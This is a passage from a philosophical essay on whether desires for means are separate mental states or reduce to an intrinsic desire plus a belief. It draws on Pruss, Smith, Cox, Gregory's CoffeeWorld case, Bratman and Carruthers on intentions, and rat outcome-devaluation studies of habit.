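| Playing the piano | 12 | 12 |

Jane would be keener to buy the ticket than to use it. If the piano were also only a means to something else, the strength of her desire for it would double to 24, and she would rightly prefer it to the train. Adding strengths in this way would therefore favour means over things wanted for themselves, and long chains of means over short ones. People don't usually care more about tickets than about journeys, so if they have separate desires for means, those desires don't generally add their full strength.

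It doesn't follow that people have no such desires, because a separate state need not add anything. White denies Pruss's premise that it must. A restaurant bill might list dishes at 3 and 5 and then a subtotal of 8. The subtotal is a separate entry, and a waiter could get it wrong or forget to change it after taking a dish off the bill. But a waiter who added all three numbers and charged 16 would be counting the dishes twice. Jane's desire to take the train may similarly store the result of multiplying 10 by 0.8. When she decides what to do, she uses the stored 8 instead of the desire and belief it came from. Her desire to take the train then passes on the motivation from her desire to see her friend without adding to it.

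This also answers Pruss's claim that a separate desire could only supply motivation beyond the instrumental kind. He assumes that the desire for the end and the belief have already supplied all their motivation for the action before the separate desire plays any part. If they motivate the action through the separate desire, that desire adds no extra motivation.

Smith's description of instrumental rationality is compatible with both views. According to *Instrumental Rationality* (2007), another blog post, Smith thinks people have a distinctive capacity to "multiply out" the strength of an ultimate desire and the degree of belief in the means to produce an instrumental desire of the right weight. He was answering Joseph Raz, who denied that there is a distinctive form of rationality concerned with means and ends. A reductive theorist can treat the product as a measure of how strongly the desire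 and belief together move someone, while a separate-state theorist can treat it as the strength of a new state.

Separate-state theorists still have to explain why people don't count the same reason twice. If Jane is thinking about her friend and how the train would get her there, and she also has a stored desire to take the train, something must keep both from adding weight to her decision. Perhaps her desire to see her friend and her belief about the train always affect the decision through the stored desire, or perhaps she relies on the stored desire only when she isn't thinking about her reasons. Either would prevent double counting, but each is an extra assumption that a reductive theorist doesn't need.

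If the safeguard sometimes failed, people would occasionally pursue a means more eagerly than they thought it deserved. Such cases would give some support to the separate-state view, but they could be explained in other ways. Sinhababu argues that vivid images and sensations can amplify the force of a desire. A man may want to give up smoking more than he wants to smoke, and still give in when he enters a smoky room. Similarly, Jane might rush to the station because she saw a photograph of her friend, even if she has no separate desire to take the train.

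White also doubts that we should think in terms of motivational strength, since desires "are not well conceived of as mental hydraulic forces". He could get money by stealing from his employer, and admiration by leasing a Jaguar with all his disposable income, but he isn't seriously motivated to do either. If someone says he must be weakly motivated, he wants to know what would make that true. Pruss replies that White has reasons against these things and would get the Jaguar if he could more easily afford it. But Pruss agrees that motivation is obscure, thinks desire is just as obscure, and directs his arguments only at people who accept the standard view of both.

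The strength of a desire is usually defined by what a person is disposed to choose, which makes it harder to justify adding the strengths of separate states. If Jane would give up taking the train for anything she wanted with a strength above 8, but not for anything she wanted less than that, her desire to take it has strength 8, however many internal states lie behind it. Pruss's argument needs the further assumption that each state separately influences the same choice, since only then can we add their strengths.

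### The parallel with inferred beliefs

In his most interesting objection, White compares desires with beliefs. Suppose Jane believes that it is Sunday and that if it is Sunday the pool is closed, and concludes that the pool is closed. Someone might argue that this last belief is nothing more than the two it came from. White thinks all of Pruss's arguments could be adapted to support this view, but he knows of nobody who has defended it and thinks nobody should.

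Similar arguments could be made against a separate belief that the pool is closed. Jane's beliefs that it is Sunday and that the pool closes on Sundays already explain why she leaves her swimming things at home, and they already dispose a rational person to act as if the pool were closed. The argument about strength also has a counterpart. If Jane is 0.9 confident that it is Sunday, and certain that the pool closes on Sundays and on no other day, she should be 0.9 confident that it is closed. If a separate belief had to add its own strength, her confidence would be 1.8, which makes no sense. But an inferred belief takes its confidence from the beliefs that support it and doesn't add to theirs.

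So anyone who uses these arguments against separate instrumental desires has to explain why they don't also work against inferred beliefs. One possible explanation is that Jane takes it to be true that the pool is closed in just the way she takes it to be true that today is Sunday, whereas she doesn't want exercise in the way she wants health. Arpaly and Schroeder could say this, because they tie desire to the reward system. But this is a reason to deny that Jane's attitude to exercise is the same kind of desire as her desire for health, not a reason to deny that it is a further state.

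The comparison doesn't show that every instrumental desire is a further state either. In some sense Jane also believes that the pool is closed to left-handed swimmers and to anyone called Margaret, but she has hardly stored a separate belief about each. We credit her with these beliefs because she would agree at once if someone asked. Some of her instrumental desires may likewise not be stored. She may have a stored desire to exercise, but want slightly better socks only in the sense that she would want them if the question came up.

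### Fewer states or fewer calculations

Cox gives another reason for preferring the reductive view, though he says it is perhaps the weakest. A mind needs far fewer states, and fewer dependencies between them, if desires and beliefs constitute instrumental desires than if they cause further desires. Suppose Jane knows of twenty means to health. On the reductive view, she needs one desire and twenty beliefs to want all of them. On the separate-state view, she needs twenty more desires, for a total of 41 states instead of 21. Each new desire must depend on both her desire for health and one of her beliefs, which makes forty dependencies.

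But a mind without stored instrumental desires may have to calculate more. Suppose Jane has five intrinsic desires and is choosing among twenty actions, each of which might affect all five. Working out from scratch how much she should want each action takes a hundred multiplications, and then she has to add up the results. If she has stored the answers, she only has to look up twenty numbers. She avoids even more calculation when an action is several steps away from anything she wants for itself, because she doesn't have to go through all the steps again.

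If Jane stores the answers and her desire for health weakens, she may have to revise all twenty strengths, whereas on the reductive view they change automatically. Storage suits someone who often faces the same choices and whose desires and beliefs rarely change, and the same is true of machines that store the values of actions, so the more efficient arrangement depends on the mind. A separate-state theorist doesn't have to suppose that people store a desire for every means they know of, and can allow that White has no stored desire to lease a Jaguar.

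A reductive theorist could try to reduce calculation too, by saying that Jane keeps a lasting connection between her desire for health and her belief about exercise, which records how strongly the belief should guide the desire. She could then act on this record without recalculating. But the record would have the same function as the stored 8 in the train example, and it would be hard to say why it was merely a relation between two states and not a third state.

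### Whether intentions do the remaining work

Even if Jane does store the result of her reasoning, she might store it as an intention instead of a desire. David Chan, who like Sinhababu denies that instrumental desires are desires, argued for this in 2004. He held that a supposed desire for a means has no motivational role of its own, that we don't need it for any other role, and that reason doesn't generate it. He thought that when wanting an end leads someone to pursue a means, we can explain this better by saying that the person intends to take the means. He preferred to classify what people call intrinsic desires as desires and what they call instrumental desires as intentions, because the two differ so much.

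Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) describes people as planning creatures, who often settle in advance what they are going to do. They can do this even when several options look equally attractive given their desires and beliefs. For example, if Jane could exercise equally well on Tuesday or Thursday, her desire for health doesn't settle which day she will exercise. Once she intends to exercise on Tuesday, she can arrange to meet a friend on Thursday. Bratman concludes that intentions are distinctive states of mind and not clusters of desires and beliefs.

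Intentions also lead to further planning. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, writes that plans settle questions about the future, pose problems about means and filter the possible solutions. If Jane intends to exercise on Tuesday evening, she has to work out how to get to the gym, and she can rule out ways of getting there that clash with her other plans. Bratman also thinks that planning suits people's limited resources. This helps Chan, because an intention can spare Jane from going through her reasons every time without her having any further desire. He could also say that when someone keeps pursuing a means after the reason for it has gone, only an intention has persisted.

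Peter Carruthers, drawing on cognitive science, defends a similar division. In *Decision-Making and Goals* (2025), he argues that the ordinary notion of desire conflates two very different kinds of state: goals and intentions, which result from decisions, and affective desires, which are more like emotions. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he explains that an affective desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When people consider doing something, they imagine it and its immediate consequences, and the brain's valuation networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. These responses contribute to a calculation of expected value, which results in an intention.

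Goals have effects of their own. In *The Will*, Carruthers describes a student who has the goal of studying for a test and also feels a desire to play a favourite video game. When she remembers the goal, it directs her attention to things that matter for studying, such as where she left the textbook, and suppresses competing thoughts and movements. Carruthers uses such effects to explain why, as Bratman emphasised, intentions tend to keep people from reconsidering. If the student wants to study only as a means to passing, she has a further state about the means, and that state has these effects. Carruthers's distinction then makes the disagreement between Chan and the separate-state theorist partly verbal, since the student has a separate desire to study if goals count as desires, but not if only affective states do.

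The distinction also bears on Pruss's argument about strength. Carruthers holds that intentions are "cold" states, without feeling, and have no degrees of strength in themselves, although a person's values can support them more or less strongly. So Jane's intention to take the train would not have a strength of 8 to add to that of her desire to see her friend. She may still gain some motivation from having formed the intention, because someone who values being steadfast can come to feel a desire to do what she intended. But that extra motivation comes from valuing steadfastness, not from counting the same end twice.

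Carruthers's account may also leave room for affective desires for means. If Jane imagines exercise and its benefits together, the pleasure of the benefits may become part of how she represents exercise. She would then have a warm desire to exercise as well as a cold intention, though the pleasure might never have arisen without the benefits. Chan would have to explain why this warm desire isn't instrumental.

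### Wanting means that one cannot choose

People also want means that they have no chance to take. Suppose Sarah wants to avoid severe and pointless pain. Some people tell her they are about to take her to a dentist, against her will, to have a healthy tooth pulled. If she is rational, she will want them to leave her alone, because that would spare her the pain. But the decision is theirs, and she may be unable to influence it. She can't intend that they leave her alone in the way Jane intends to go to the gym, so her wanting it can't consist in an intention.

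Many cases are less dramatic. A farmer can want rain for the sake of the crops, and a patient can want a surgeon to have slept well. Malle and Knobe (2001) point out that someone can desire world peace without planning to take any steps towards it. This desire can be instrumental, as when a father wants peace only so that his son won't have to fight. Smith could raise the same difficulty for Chan without giving up the reductive view. In Smith and Harcourt, he says that only some of a person's means-end beliefs concern possible actions, so the connection between instrumental rationality and intention is "more oblique" than people often think.

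A person can want to do something without intending to do it, even when he is able to act, as one of Bratman's own examples shows. Bratman plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. Both games are difficult, so it makes sense for him to try for each target. But it would be irrational to intend to hit both, since he knows he can't, and he has no more reason to intend one than the other. Bratman concludes that he can hit a target intentionally without having intended to hit it. If he wants the reward, though, it is natural to say that he wants to hit the first target as a means to it, and wants to hit the second for the same reason. Desires can conflict in this way without irrationality, as when Bratman wants to play basketball today and also to finish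 his paper, knowing that he can't do both.

Chan can answer that these cases don't require a further state. Sarah wants to avoid pain and believes that she will avoid it if the people leave her alone. These could explain why she pleads with them and why she is relieved if they change their minds. Bratman's player may have only a desire for the reward, beliefs about how to win it, and an intention to try for each target. But Chan must then either deny that Sarah really wants the people to leave her alone or accept that some instrumental desires consist of an intrinsic desire and a belief, as Smith holds. Sarah's case therefore counts against replacing all instrumental desires with intentions, but it does not support a separate-state theory over Smith's.

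## Whether a desire for the means can outlive its reasons

Suppose Jane stops believing that exercise is good for her health. On the reductive view, her desire to exercise must end at once, because that belief was part of the desire. On the separate-state view, the desire might last a little longer.

### Why instrumental desires seem to disappear

In a passage that Cox quotes, Smith calls it "a striking fact" that instrumental desires disappear immediately when someone loses the intrinsic desire or the means-end belief. He argues that this would be hard to explain if the intrinsic desire and the belief had merely helped cause the instrumental desire. He concludes that they are parts of it, and that it ends when either part is lost.

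In *Theorizing about desire*, a man stops eating a plastic apple once he discovers what it is. His desire to eat the apple seems to disappear along with the belief that gave him a reason to eat it, but a separate-state theorist would also expect him to stop. Rational people normally give up a desire when they notice that the reason for it has gone, and he can hardly fail to notice this with the apple in his hand. To distinguish the two views, we need a case in which someone loses the belief without connecting the loss to the desire.

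Pruss assumes that anyone who has an instrumental desire for a thing believes that it is a means to something they desire. Suppose that Jane's instrumental desire to exercise is a separate state, and that she stops believing that exercise is a means to anything she wants. Pruss thinks that mental life has a certain inertia, so the change of belief would not immediately remove the desire or make it intrinsic. For a while, then, Jane would have an instrumental desire without the belief that Pruss assumes it requires. He concludes that her desire was never a separate state.

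A separate-state theorist can reject the premise, since accepting it amounts to denying that there are stray instrumental desires. She can also accept the premise and reject the conclusion. Pruss assumes that whether a desire is instrumental depends only on what it is like in itself, though he grants that one might question this. Being a widow, for example, depends on more than what a woman is like in herself, since she becomes one when her husband dies even if nothing changes within her. If being instrumental likewise depends on how a desire is related to the person's present beliefs, Jane's desire stops being instrumental as soon as she loses her belief. But the separate-state theorist needs only the desire itself to remain, and it may.

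In the comments on Pruss's post, Heath White suggests another way out. If Jane stopped caring about health, she could no longer believe that exercise leads to something she wants by making her healthy. But she might still believe that exercise leads to something or other that she wants, and White thinks this would be enough to keep her desire to exercise instrumental. Pruss replies that we can suppose she loses this general belief too. If her desire to exercise is a separate state, some motivation to exercise should remain even then.

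### Cox's inference to the best explanation

Smith and Pruss both assume that a desire, once caused, would continue by itself. Cox thinks this makes Smith's argument too quick, because an instrumental desire might keep depending on its base, as a light depends on its switch. This possibility is equally a problem for Pruss, because a desire that needs its base to sustain it would have no inertia.

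Cox still thinks Smith's conclusion best explains how instrumental desires behave. If the base constitutes the desire, we need no further assumption to explain why they end together. If the base causes the desire, we must also assume that the desire keeps depending on the base after it has formed. Cox thinks there is every reason to expect this dependence to break down sometimes, as a light may stay on when its switch jams. Some people would then have stray instrumental desires. He writes that if there are any, they remain "unobserved", and he gives this lack of observed cases more weight than his arguments about efficiency and redundancy. But he accepts that the evidence is indirect and that the question is empirical.

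His argument depends on a claim that he states in two ways. He first says that people who lose part of the base will lose the instrumental desire if they are fully rational, in the sense that concerns a person's dispositions. Both views can explain this, since a rational disposition might work by removing a separate desire that no longer has a reason behind it. In his main argument, he leaves out the condition about rationality. If everyone lost the desire, however irrational they were, that would favour the reductive view, but this is a much stronger claim, and we can't establish it by observing people at their most rational.

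Stray desires would also be hard to observe even if people often had them. To notice that she still wants to exercise for no reason, Jane has to think about the desire and its missing reason together, which would normally get rid of the desire. She might then remember only that she stopped wanting to exercise when she saw that it was useless. As a rough illustration, suppose that instrumental desires are separate states, that people fail to drop 2% of those whose reasons have gone, and that they notice one in ten of these failures. The chance that someone notices none in 100 cases is then (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. On the reductive view, the chance is 1. With these numbers, never having noticed a stray desire would favour the reductive view only slightly.

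People may also confuse a desire's losing its point with its ceasing to exist. The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) describes Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley's theory that a desire relates a person to two propositions: the object of the desire and a condition under which the desire applies. If the condition fails, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated, but cancelled. A child's desire for Santa to have a nice Christmas may be an example. We could extend this theory to Jane by saying that her desire to exercise applies only if exercise is good for her. If it isn't, her desire is cancelled, but she may still have it, just as the child still wants Santa to have a nice Christmas although there is no Santa. Cancellation would depend on whether exercise is in fact good for her, so it could happen long before she changes her mind.

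### The shopper and the café

Alex Gregory, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, argues in *Structural Rationality in Desire* that people do have stray instrumental desires. He presented the paper at an LSE seminar in January 2024 (*Choice Group Seminar by Alex Gregory (University of Southampton)*, 2024). The online philosophy directory PhilPeople lists it as published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2025.

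Gregory first describes shopping for eggs, milk, honey and other groceries from a memorised list. He may remember that he wants milk without remembering why. This is why memorising a list helps, since it would be inconvenient to have to recall what each item was for in order to recall that he wanted it. He thinks the natural explanation is that his desire for milk is a separate state, which he can recall without recalling what it is based on.

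Gregory doesn't regard this argument as decisive. He allows that a desire for pancakes and a belief that they need milk might dispose the shopper to think of just the milk when in the shop, though he finds this rather ad hoc. It seems less ad hoc given that desires often influence people without coming to mind, as Jane's desire for health may when she laces up her shoes. The shopper's desire for pancakes may likewise be influencing him even though he isn't thinking about them.

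The shopper might also be remembering a fact about himself. If he reads "milk" on a piece of paper, he can infer that he has some reason to buy it, even though the paper contains no desire. A memorised list could work the same way. And if he could say what the milk was for after a moment's thought, he still has the whole base, so the case does not show that his desire could exist without it.

If the shopper has permanently forgotten why he wanted milk, the case is harder for the reductive view. A defender could borrow White's suggestion and say that he still believes milk is a means to something he wants. But Smith's complex requires a belief about how to get the particular thing the person desires, and this belief doesn't identify that thing. The defender would have to say that the shopper also has a general desire to take the means to his ends, and that his desire for milk now consists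 of that desire and the general belief. The parts of his desire for milk would then have been replaced without his noticing any difference.

Gregory puts more weight on his other case. A man wants pleasure, believes that a café called CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, and so comes to want to go there next week. A friend then tells him that the coffee is awful. He accepts this, but only as general information, and doesn't connect it with his desire to go. If you ask him whether CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, he will remember what his friend told him and say no, but if you ask whether he wants to go there next week, he will say yes. He might notice the mismatch if you asked both questions together, but until then he can go on wanting to visit.

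Gregory thinks that this kind of failure is common, because it takes mental work to bring our desires into line with new information. He points out that Smith already accepts that people can similarly fail to put a desire and a relevant belief together. If people can be slow to form an instrumental desire, it seems likely that they can also be slow to give one up. But the reductive view gives a reason for the difference, since joining a desire and a belief may take work, whereas losing either one is enough to end the instrumental desire.

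Gregory's example therefore has to be realistic to be convincing. Cox, who treats the question as empirical, could accept that a creature like the man in the example is possible but deny that people are like that. A single real case would refute the claim that every instrumental desire is nothing over and above its base, but the claim could still be true of most instrumental desires.

### A new intrinsic desire, or an old intention

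A reductive theorist might reply that the man now wants to go to CoffeeWorld for its own sake. People sometimes acquire intrinsic desires this way. In Gregory's example, someone takes up ballet only to impress a love interest but comes to value it for itself. Gregory answers that the man would probably stop wanting to go if you reminded him that he had wanted to go only for the coffee. We wouldn't expect this if he wanted to go for its own sake. A dancer who has come to love ballet won't give it up on learning that the love interest is unimpressed.

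Gregory can't rely just on the fact that a little reasoning would remove the desire, because he thinks reasoning can change intrinsic desires too. According to a review in *Mind*, he argues for this in his book *Desire as Belief* (2021). But he can point out that a fact about the quality of the coffee removes the desire, and that fact should make no difference to someone who just wants to be at CoffeeWorld.

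It is also hard to see where an intrinsic desire would have come from. On the reductive view, the man's original desire ended when he lost his belief, so it can't have turned into anything else. The intrinsic desire must have appeared at that moment or existed already. The dancer had plenty of time to come to love dancing, but this man has never been to CoffeeWorld, and the only change is that he has heard something bad about it.

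According to the review, Gregory also thinks some desires, such as many people's desire for health, are not determinately intrinsic or instrumental. If the man's desire to visit is one of these, it may be wrong to call it a stray instrumental desire. But it would still have outlived the belief, and the reductive theorist would have to explain what it consists of.

Another reply is that only an intention remains. Intentions tend to resist reconsideration, so the man's plan to visit might persist after its reason has gone. Many everyday lapses seem to be like this. If Jane's husband tells her at breakfast that he has bought milk, but she is halfway to the shop that evening before she remembers, it is natural to say she was carrying out an old plan.

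Gregory has two answers to this. The first is that people arguably can't intend to do something they have no desire to do, so if the intention survives, a desire must survive with it. This won't convince Chan, who thinks that what we call desires for means are really intentions. Chan must accept that an intention can outlast the reasons for it, but that is no stranger than a desire outlasting them.

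Gregory also answers by changing the case so that the man never intended to go. Suppose CoffeeWorld is in a distant country that the man will never visit. He dreams of going there because he has heard that the coffee is extraordinary, and then learns that its reputation is a marketing ploy by the tourism board. Gregory thinks the man might irrationally go on wanting to visit, although he never intended to.

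The new case doesn't involve an intention, but it does involve fantasy. A person can enjoy daydreaming about wonderful coffee at a faraway café while knowing that the coffee there is awful. The man's wish might then depend on what he imagines rather than persisting by itself. A plainer example is a farmer who wants rain on Thursday because he thinks his seedlings need it. While he is ordering seed for next year, an adviser tells him that his seedlings do better in dry soil, and he believes her. On Thursday he sees dark clouds and is pleased, until he remembers what she said. He can't have intended that it rain, and he wasn't daydreaming. His brief pleasure seems to come from a desire that had outlived its reason.

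### Whether the belief has really gone

Reductive theorists have a better reply, which Gregory hardly discusses. Perhaps the farmer and the man in the CoffeeWorld case have not lost their old beliefs. People can have inconsistent beliefs, and learning something new doesn't automatically remove the old beliefs it contradicts. The man may now believe that the coffee is awful while still believing that it is pleasant. The new belief would guide his answer when you ask about the coffee, and the old one would guide his thinking about next week. If so, he still has the intrinsic desire and the means-end belief underlying his desire to go, so that desire isn't stray.

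Beliefs can lag behind in this way. Someone who has moved the kitchen clock may keep glancing at the wall where it used to hang, even though she could tell you where it is now. The reductive theorist can therefore explain the CoffeeWorld case without supposing a new kind of failure. But the reductive theorist has to explain every apparent stray desire this way, whereas a separate-state theorist can accept that outdated beliefs explain some of them.

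If the old belief survives, it should have other effects. The man might recommend CoffeeWorld to a colleague, skip his usual coffee that morning to enjoy the better one more, or be surprised by the first sip. If he would do none of these things and still wants to go, there is little reason to think he has kept the belief. A theorist who insisted he must have kept it, just because he still wants to go, would be assuming the reductive view.

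It would be difficult to find out by asking him. If you ask what he is looking forward to about the visit, he will have to think about the visit and the coffee together, and may then stop wanting to go. What he does unprompted, such as skipping his morning coffee, would be better evidence.

Or he may have lost only some of his confidence. Suppose he wants a pleasant cup of coffee with strength 10, can't get one anywhere else, and was 0.9 confident of getting one at CoffeeWorld. By the simple calculation, he wanted to go with strength 9. He knows his friend is fussy, so the friend's remark lowers his confidence only to 0.2, and he should still want to go with strength 2. He will say that the coffee isn't pleasant, because he thinks it probably isn't, and he will also say that he wants to go. Gregory describes these same two answers, but here they don't conflict, and the reductive view can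 explain both.

Whether this case is a difficulty for the reductive theory depends on how much he wants to go. Suppose he also wants, with strength 5, to see a film that is on at the same time. He should now prefer the film. If he turns it down because he would rather go to CoffeeWorld, he seems to be acting on something like the old strength of 9, which his present confidence does not support. Some remaining hope of good coffee would not explain his choice. A separate-state theorist can say that he stored the old strength and never revised it. A reductive theorist could still suggest that his old confidence survives alongside the new, or that he has a plan he is reluctant to reconsider.

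White's general belief might also survive. The man may remember deciding to go and assume that he had a good reason, in which case he still believes that the visit is a means to something he wants. We could follow Pruss and stipulate that he has lost this belief too, but that makes the case less realistic, because someone who thought a visit would do him no good would be much more likely to notice that he still wanted to go. It is therefore harder to be confident that the desire would survive when the case more clearly excludes every possible base.

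A reductive theorist could also accept that the beliefs have gone and say that they leave behind only a tendency to head for CoffeeWorld and to say yes when someone asks about going. But then a state that inclines the man to go has outlived the base, and on an action-based theory of desire it is hard to deny that this state is a desire. The theorist could call it a mere habit, which is plausible for things people have done many times, but the man has never been to CoffeeWorld.

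### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory argues in *Desire as Belief* that to desire something is to believe that one has a reason to bring it about. On this theory, the man's desire to go to CoffeeWorld is his belief that he has a reason to go. He inferred it from his belief about the coffee, and it has outlasted that belief. People often keep believing a conclusion after they have given up the evidence for it, so stray instrumental desires would be an ordinary kind of mistake.

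The theory also strengthens White's comparison between instrumental desires and inferred beliefs. If wanting the means is an inferred belief about one's reasons, anyone who thinks inferred beliefs can be states separate from the beliefs they are inferred from should say the same about instrumental desires.

Many philosophers reject the theory. The review in *Mind* describes someone who has been working in the hot sun and feels strongly inclined to drink from a vat of paint because its colour and creamy texture resemble those of a strawberry smoothie. This person is convinced there is no reason to drink it. The reviewer thinks the inclination is a desire, and finds it implausible that the person also believes there is a weighty reason to drink the paint. McCormack (2023) argues in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence,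 and defends the rival view that desires involve something like a perceptual appearance of value.

The rival view fits the paint case better than the café example. Appearances often persist when we know they are misleading. A straight stick half in water still looks bent, and the paint still looks delicious. But the man stops wanting to go to CoffeeWorld once he sees how his friend's remark bears on the visit, much as he would give up a belief. So Gregory's theory might be wrong about desires in general but nearly right about stray instrumental ones.

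Smith could agree that the man still believes he has a reason to go, but deny that this belief is a desire. Gregory's argument from the CoffeeWorld case doesn't assume his theory of desire, but without the theory he needs evidence that the man is drawn towards going and doesn't merely think he has a reason to go. If the man would feel disappointed to hear that CoffeeWorld had closed, before he thought about the coffee, that would be some evidence.

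### A rule that people can break

Gregory introduces these cases to defend a rule of rationality that requires people to desire the means to their ends. If you want beer and believe you can get some at the pub, you should want to go to the pub. The rule is about whether your attitudes fit together, so you could also satisfy it if you stopped wanting beer.

As it stands, the rule asks too much. Suppose your fingernails are slightly too long, and you know that you could shorten them with a chainsaw. You aren't irrational if you have no desire to do so. Gregory therefore restricts the rule to cases in which you attend to the fact that something is a means to what you desire. If *E* is your desiring the end, *B* your believing that something is a means to it, *M* your desiring that means, and *A* your attending to the connection, the rule is:

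*A* → Req ¬(*E* ∧ *B* ∧ ¬*M*)

"Req" means "rationality requires that". Attention comes before the requirement because you could otherwise comply with it just by thinking about something else.

The rule still has surprising results. If you want a larger house and realize that you could afford one by killing your father for his money, the rule requires you to want to kill him. Gregory accepts this but says the desire should be extraordinarily weak, and far weaker than your desires not to kill him.

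Gregory also restricts the rule to ends that you want intrinsically. Suppose you want money only because you think it will make you happy, and a well-paid job would make you miserable. You needn't want the job, because it is not a means to happiness. Yet people do end up wanting such jobs. Gregory says this is because they often reason from one instrumental desire to another, as when someone who wants to make lasagne works out what to buy without asking why she wants lasagne. This is quicker than reasoning from what they want for its own sake, but it can lead them to want things that defeat their original purpose. A separate-state theorist can easily explain this, because a stored desire for money could guide someone's reasoning when they aren't thinking about happiness. A reductive theorist can say that the person has connected the desire for happiness with the beliefs that money brings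 happiness and that the job brings money, but not with the belief that the job would bring misery.

A rule like Gregory's makes sense only if people can break it, as Finlay also says of norms of reason. Gregory thinks the reductive view may make his rule redundant, since there would be no further desire for the rule to require. Whether it does depends on what the "suitable relation" between a desire and a belief is. If attending to the connection between them were enough, everyone the rule applied to would already have the desire for the means, and nobody could break it. But if the belief must also guide the desire, someone could have the connection clearly in mind and still not want the means. On Smith's own account in Smith and Harcourt, instrumental rationality is coherence between intrinsic desires and means-end beliefs, which people can also fail to achieve.

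Gregory's theory of desire has a similar problem with another rule he endorses, which requires you to desire to do whatever you believe you have reason to do. If the desire is the same thing as the belief, nobody could break this rule. Gregory may mean the rule for people who don't accept his theory. But people who do accept the theory can't object to the reductive view merely because it would make a rule of rationality impossible to break.

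Gregory's rule about means forbids wanting an end, believing that something is a means to it, and not wanting the means. The man in the CoffeeWorld case doesn't break this rule by wanting to go to CoffeeWorld, because he no longer believes that going there is a means to pleasure. If he is irrational, it is because he breaks a different rule, against continuing to want something merely as a means when you no longer believe that it is a means to anything you want. That rule seems just as sensible, but on the reductive view nobody could break it, because the desire would end with the belief. A reductive theorist who agrees that the man has made a mistake must therefore say that the mistake is an outdated belief or plan.

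## Habits in animals and people as evidence

Everyday life seems to offer many candidates for stray instrumental desires, which Cox holds remain unobserved. Morris (2022) points out in *Habits of thought* that people take their usual route to work even though they know it is closed for construction, and reach for a morning coffee while trying to give up caffeine. Psychologists have studied this kind of persistence for more than forty years, first in rats and later in people. A stray instrumental desire could remain after someone loses either the desire for the end or the belief about the means. In most of the experiments the subject loses only the desire, whereas the man in the CoffeeWorld case loses only the belief.

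### Taking away the desire for the food

Psychologists call the standard method outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive away from the lever, by letting the rat eat its fill of them or giving it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses without delivering any food.

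The lever is absent while the pellets lose their appeal, so the rat can't learn then that pressing leads to something nasty. It can't learn this during the test either, because no pellets arrive. If it presses less from the start, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that they didn't have to work for. They then used illness to give some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and others an aversion to the free food. The first group pressed less than the second. Both groups were hungry and had been ill, so neither hunger nor illness could explain the difference.

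In experiments that Adams published in 1982, longer training changed how rats responded when food pellets lost their appeal. Rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses then pressed less, but rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. On the usual interpretation, the surroundings had come to trigger the press automatically in the rats with more training, and psychologists call such behaviour a habit.

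In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed criteria for deciding whether an animal's action rests on a belief and a desire. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, set out the same idea as two conditions for devaluation experiments. The animal must know that the action brings the outcome, and it must be able to evaluate the outcome in light of its current needs and use that evaluation to decide whether to act. Devaluation mainly tests the second condition. An experimenter could test the first more directly by delivering pellets automatically unless the rat presses a lever. A rat that presses because it believes that pressing brings pellets should stop once it has had time to learn about the change.

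The lightly trained rat fits these criteria well and behaves as Smith and Cox would predict. When it stops wanting the pellets, its tendency to press for them falls without further experience at the lever. Separate-state theorists can explain this too. The rat might form a new desire to press each time it encounters the lever, or revise an old one as soon as the lever makes it think of the pellets. The heavily trained rat is the better test, because its pressing no longer depends on how much it wants the food.

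### Three explanations of continued pressing

The heavily trained rat may have a stray desire, meaning that it came to want to press the lever because it wanted pellets, and still wants to press now that it no longer wants them. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the press like a reflex, without any desire. Or the rat may have acquired an intrinsic desire to press, much as Gregory's dancer came to love ballet. Only a stray desire would be a problem for the reductive view.

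We can use an action-based theory of desire to tell a desire from a bare response. A rat that wanted to press the lever would do other things in order to press it, such as pushing aside a box that blocked it. A rat with only a bare response would press when it was in the usual position, but would do nothing to get there.

We can then distinguish a stray desire from an intrinsic one by using Gregory's test for the CoffeeWorld case, which is to remind the subject of the missing reason.

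| Situation | Stray desire | Bare response | Intrinsic desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the lever takes an unfamiliar action | Takes the action and presses | Does not take the action | Takes the action and presses |
| The lever is in unfamiliar surroundings | Presses | Presses less or not at all | Presses |
| The subject notices that it has no further reason to press | Stops | May continue | Continues |

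In the usual experiment, the rat is in a familiar box with a familiar lever, and all three explanations predict that it will press. It is also hard to remind a rat that it no longer has a reason to press. The experimenter could deliver the unwanted pellets after each press, but this would give the rat a new, unpleasant experience of pressing, which might make it stop regardless of what had kept it pressing before.

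Brain research gives some support to the idea of a bare response. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* reviews experiments on the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats with damage to its outer part remained sensitive to the value of the food even after extended training, whereas rats with damage to its inner part formed habits early. The outer part receives much of its input from sensory and motor areas of the cortex. It is also involved in grooming and in learning to balance on a rotating rod, neither of which seems to require a desire for each movement.

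These experiments suggest that persistent pressing depends on something other than what the rat knows about the results of pressing and how much it currently values the food. Separate-state theorists need this further factor to exist and to be a desire. The location of the damage doesn't settle whether it is a desire, because the same region could in principle store a desire to press.

Psychologists also disagree about what a habit consists of. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, the common view is that a habit links a stimulus directly to a response and competes with goal-directed control. A rival view is that frequently repeated movements join into a sequence, which the animal then performs as a unit. A person who types a familiar password doesn't separately want to press each key. Similarly, a rat might choose the whole sequence of approaching the lever, pressing it and going to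 the food tray, without evaluating the press by itself. This would explain why the press seems insensitive to its outcome, and the explanation doesn't require the rat to have a desire to press.

### When the old desire has not gone

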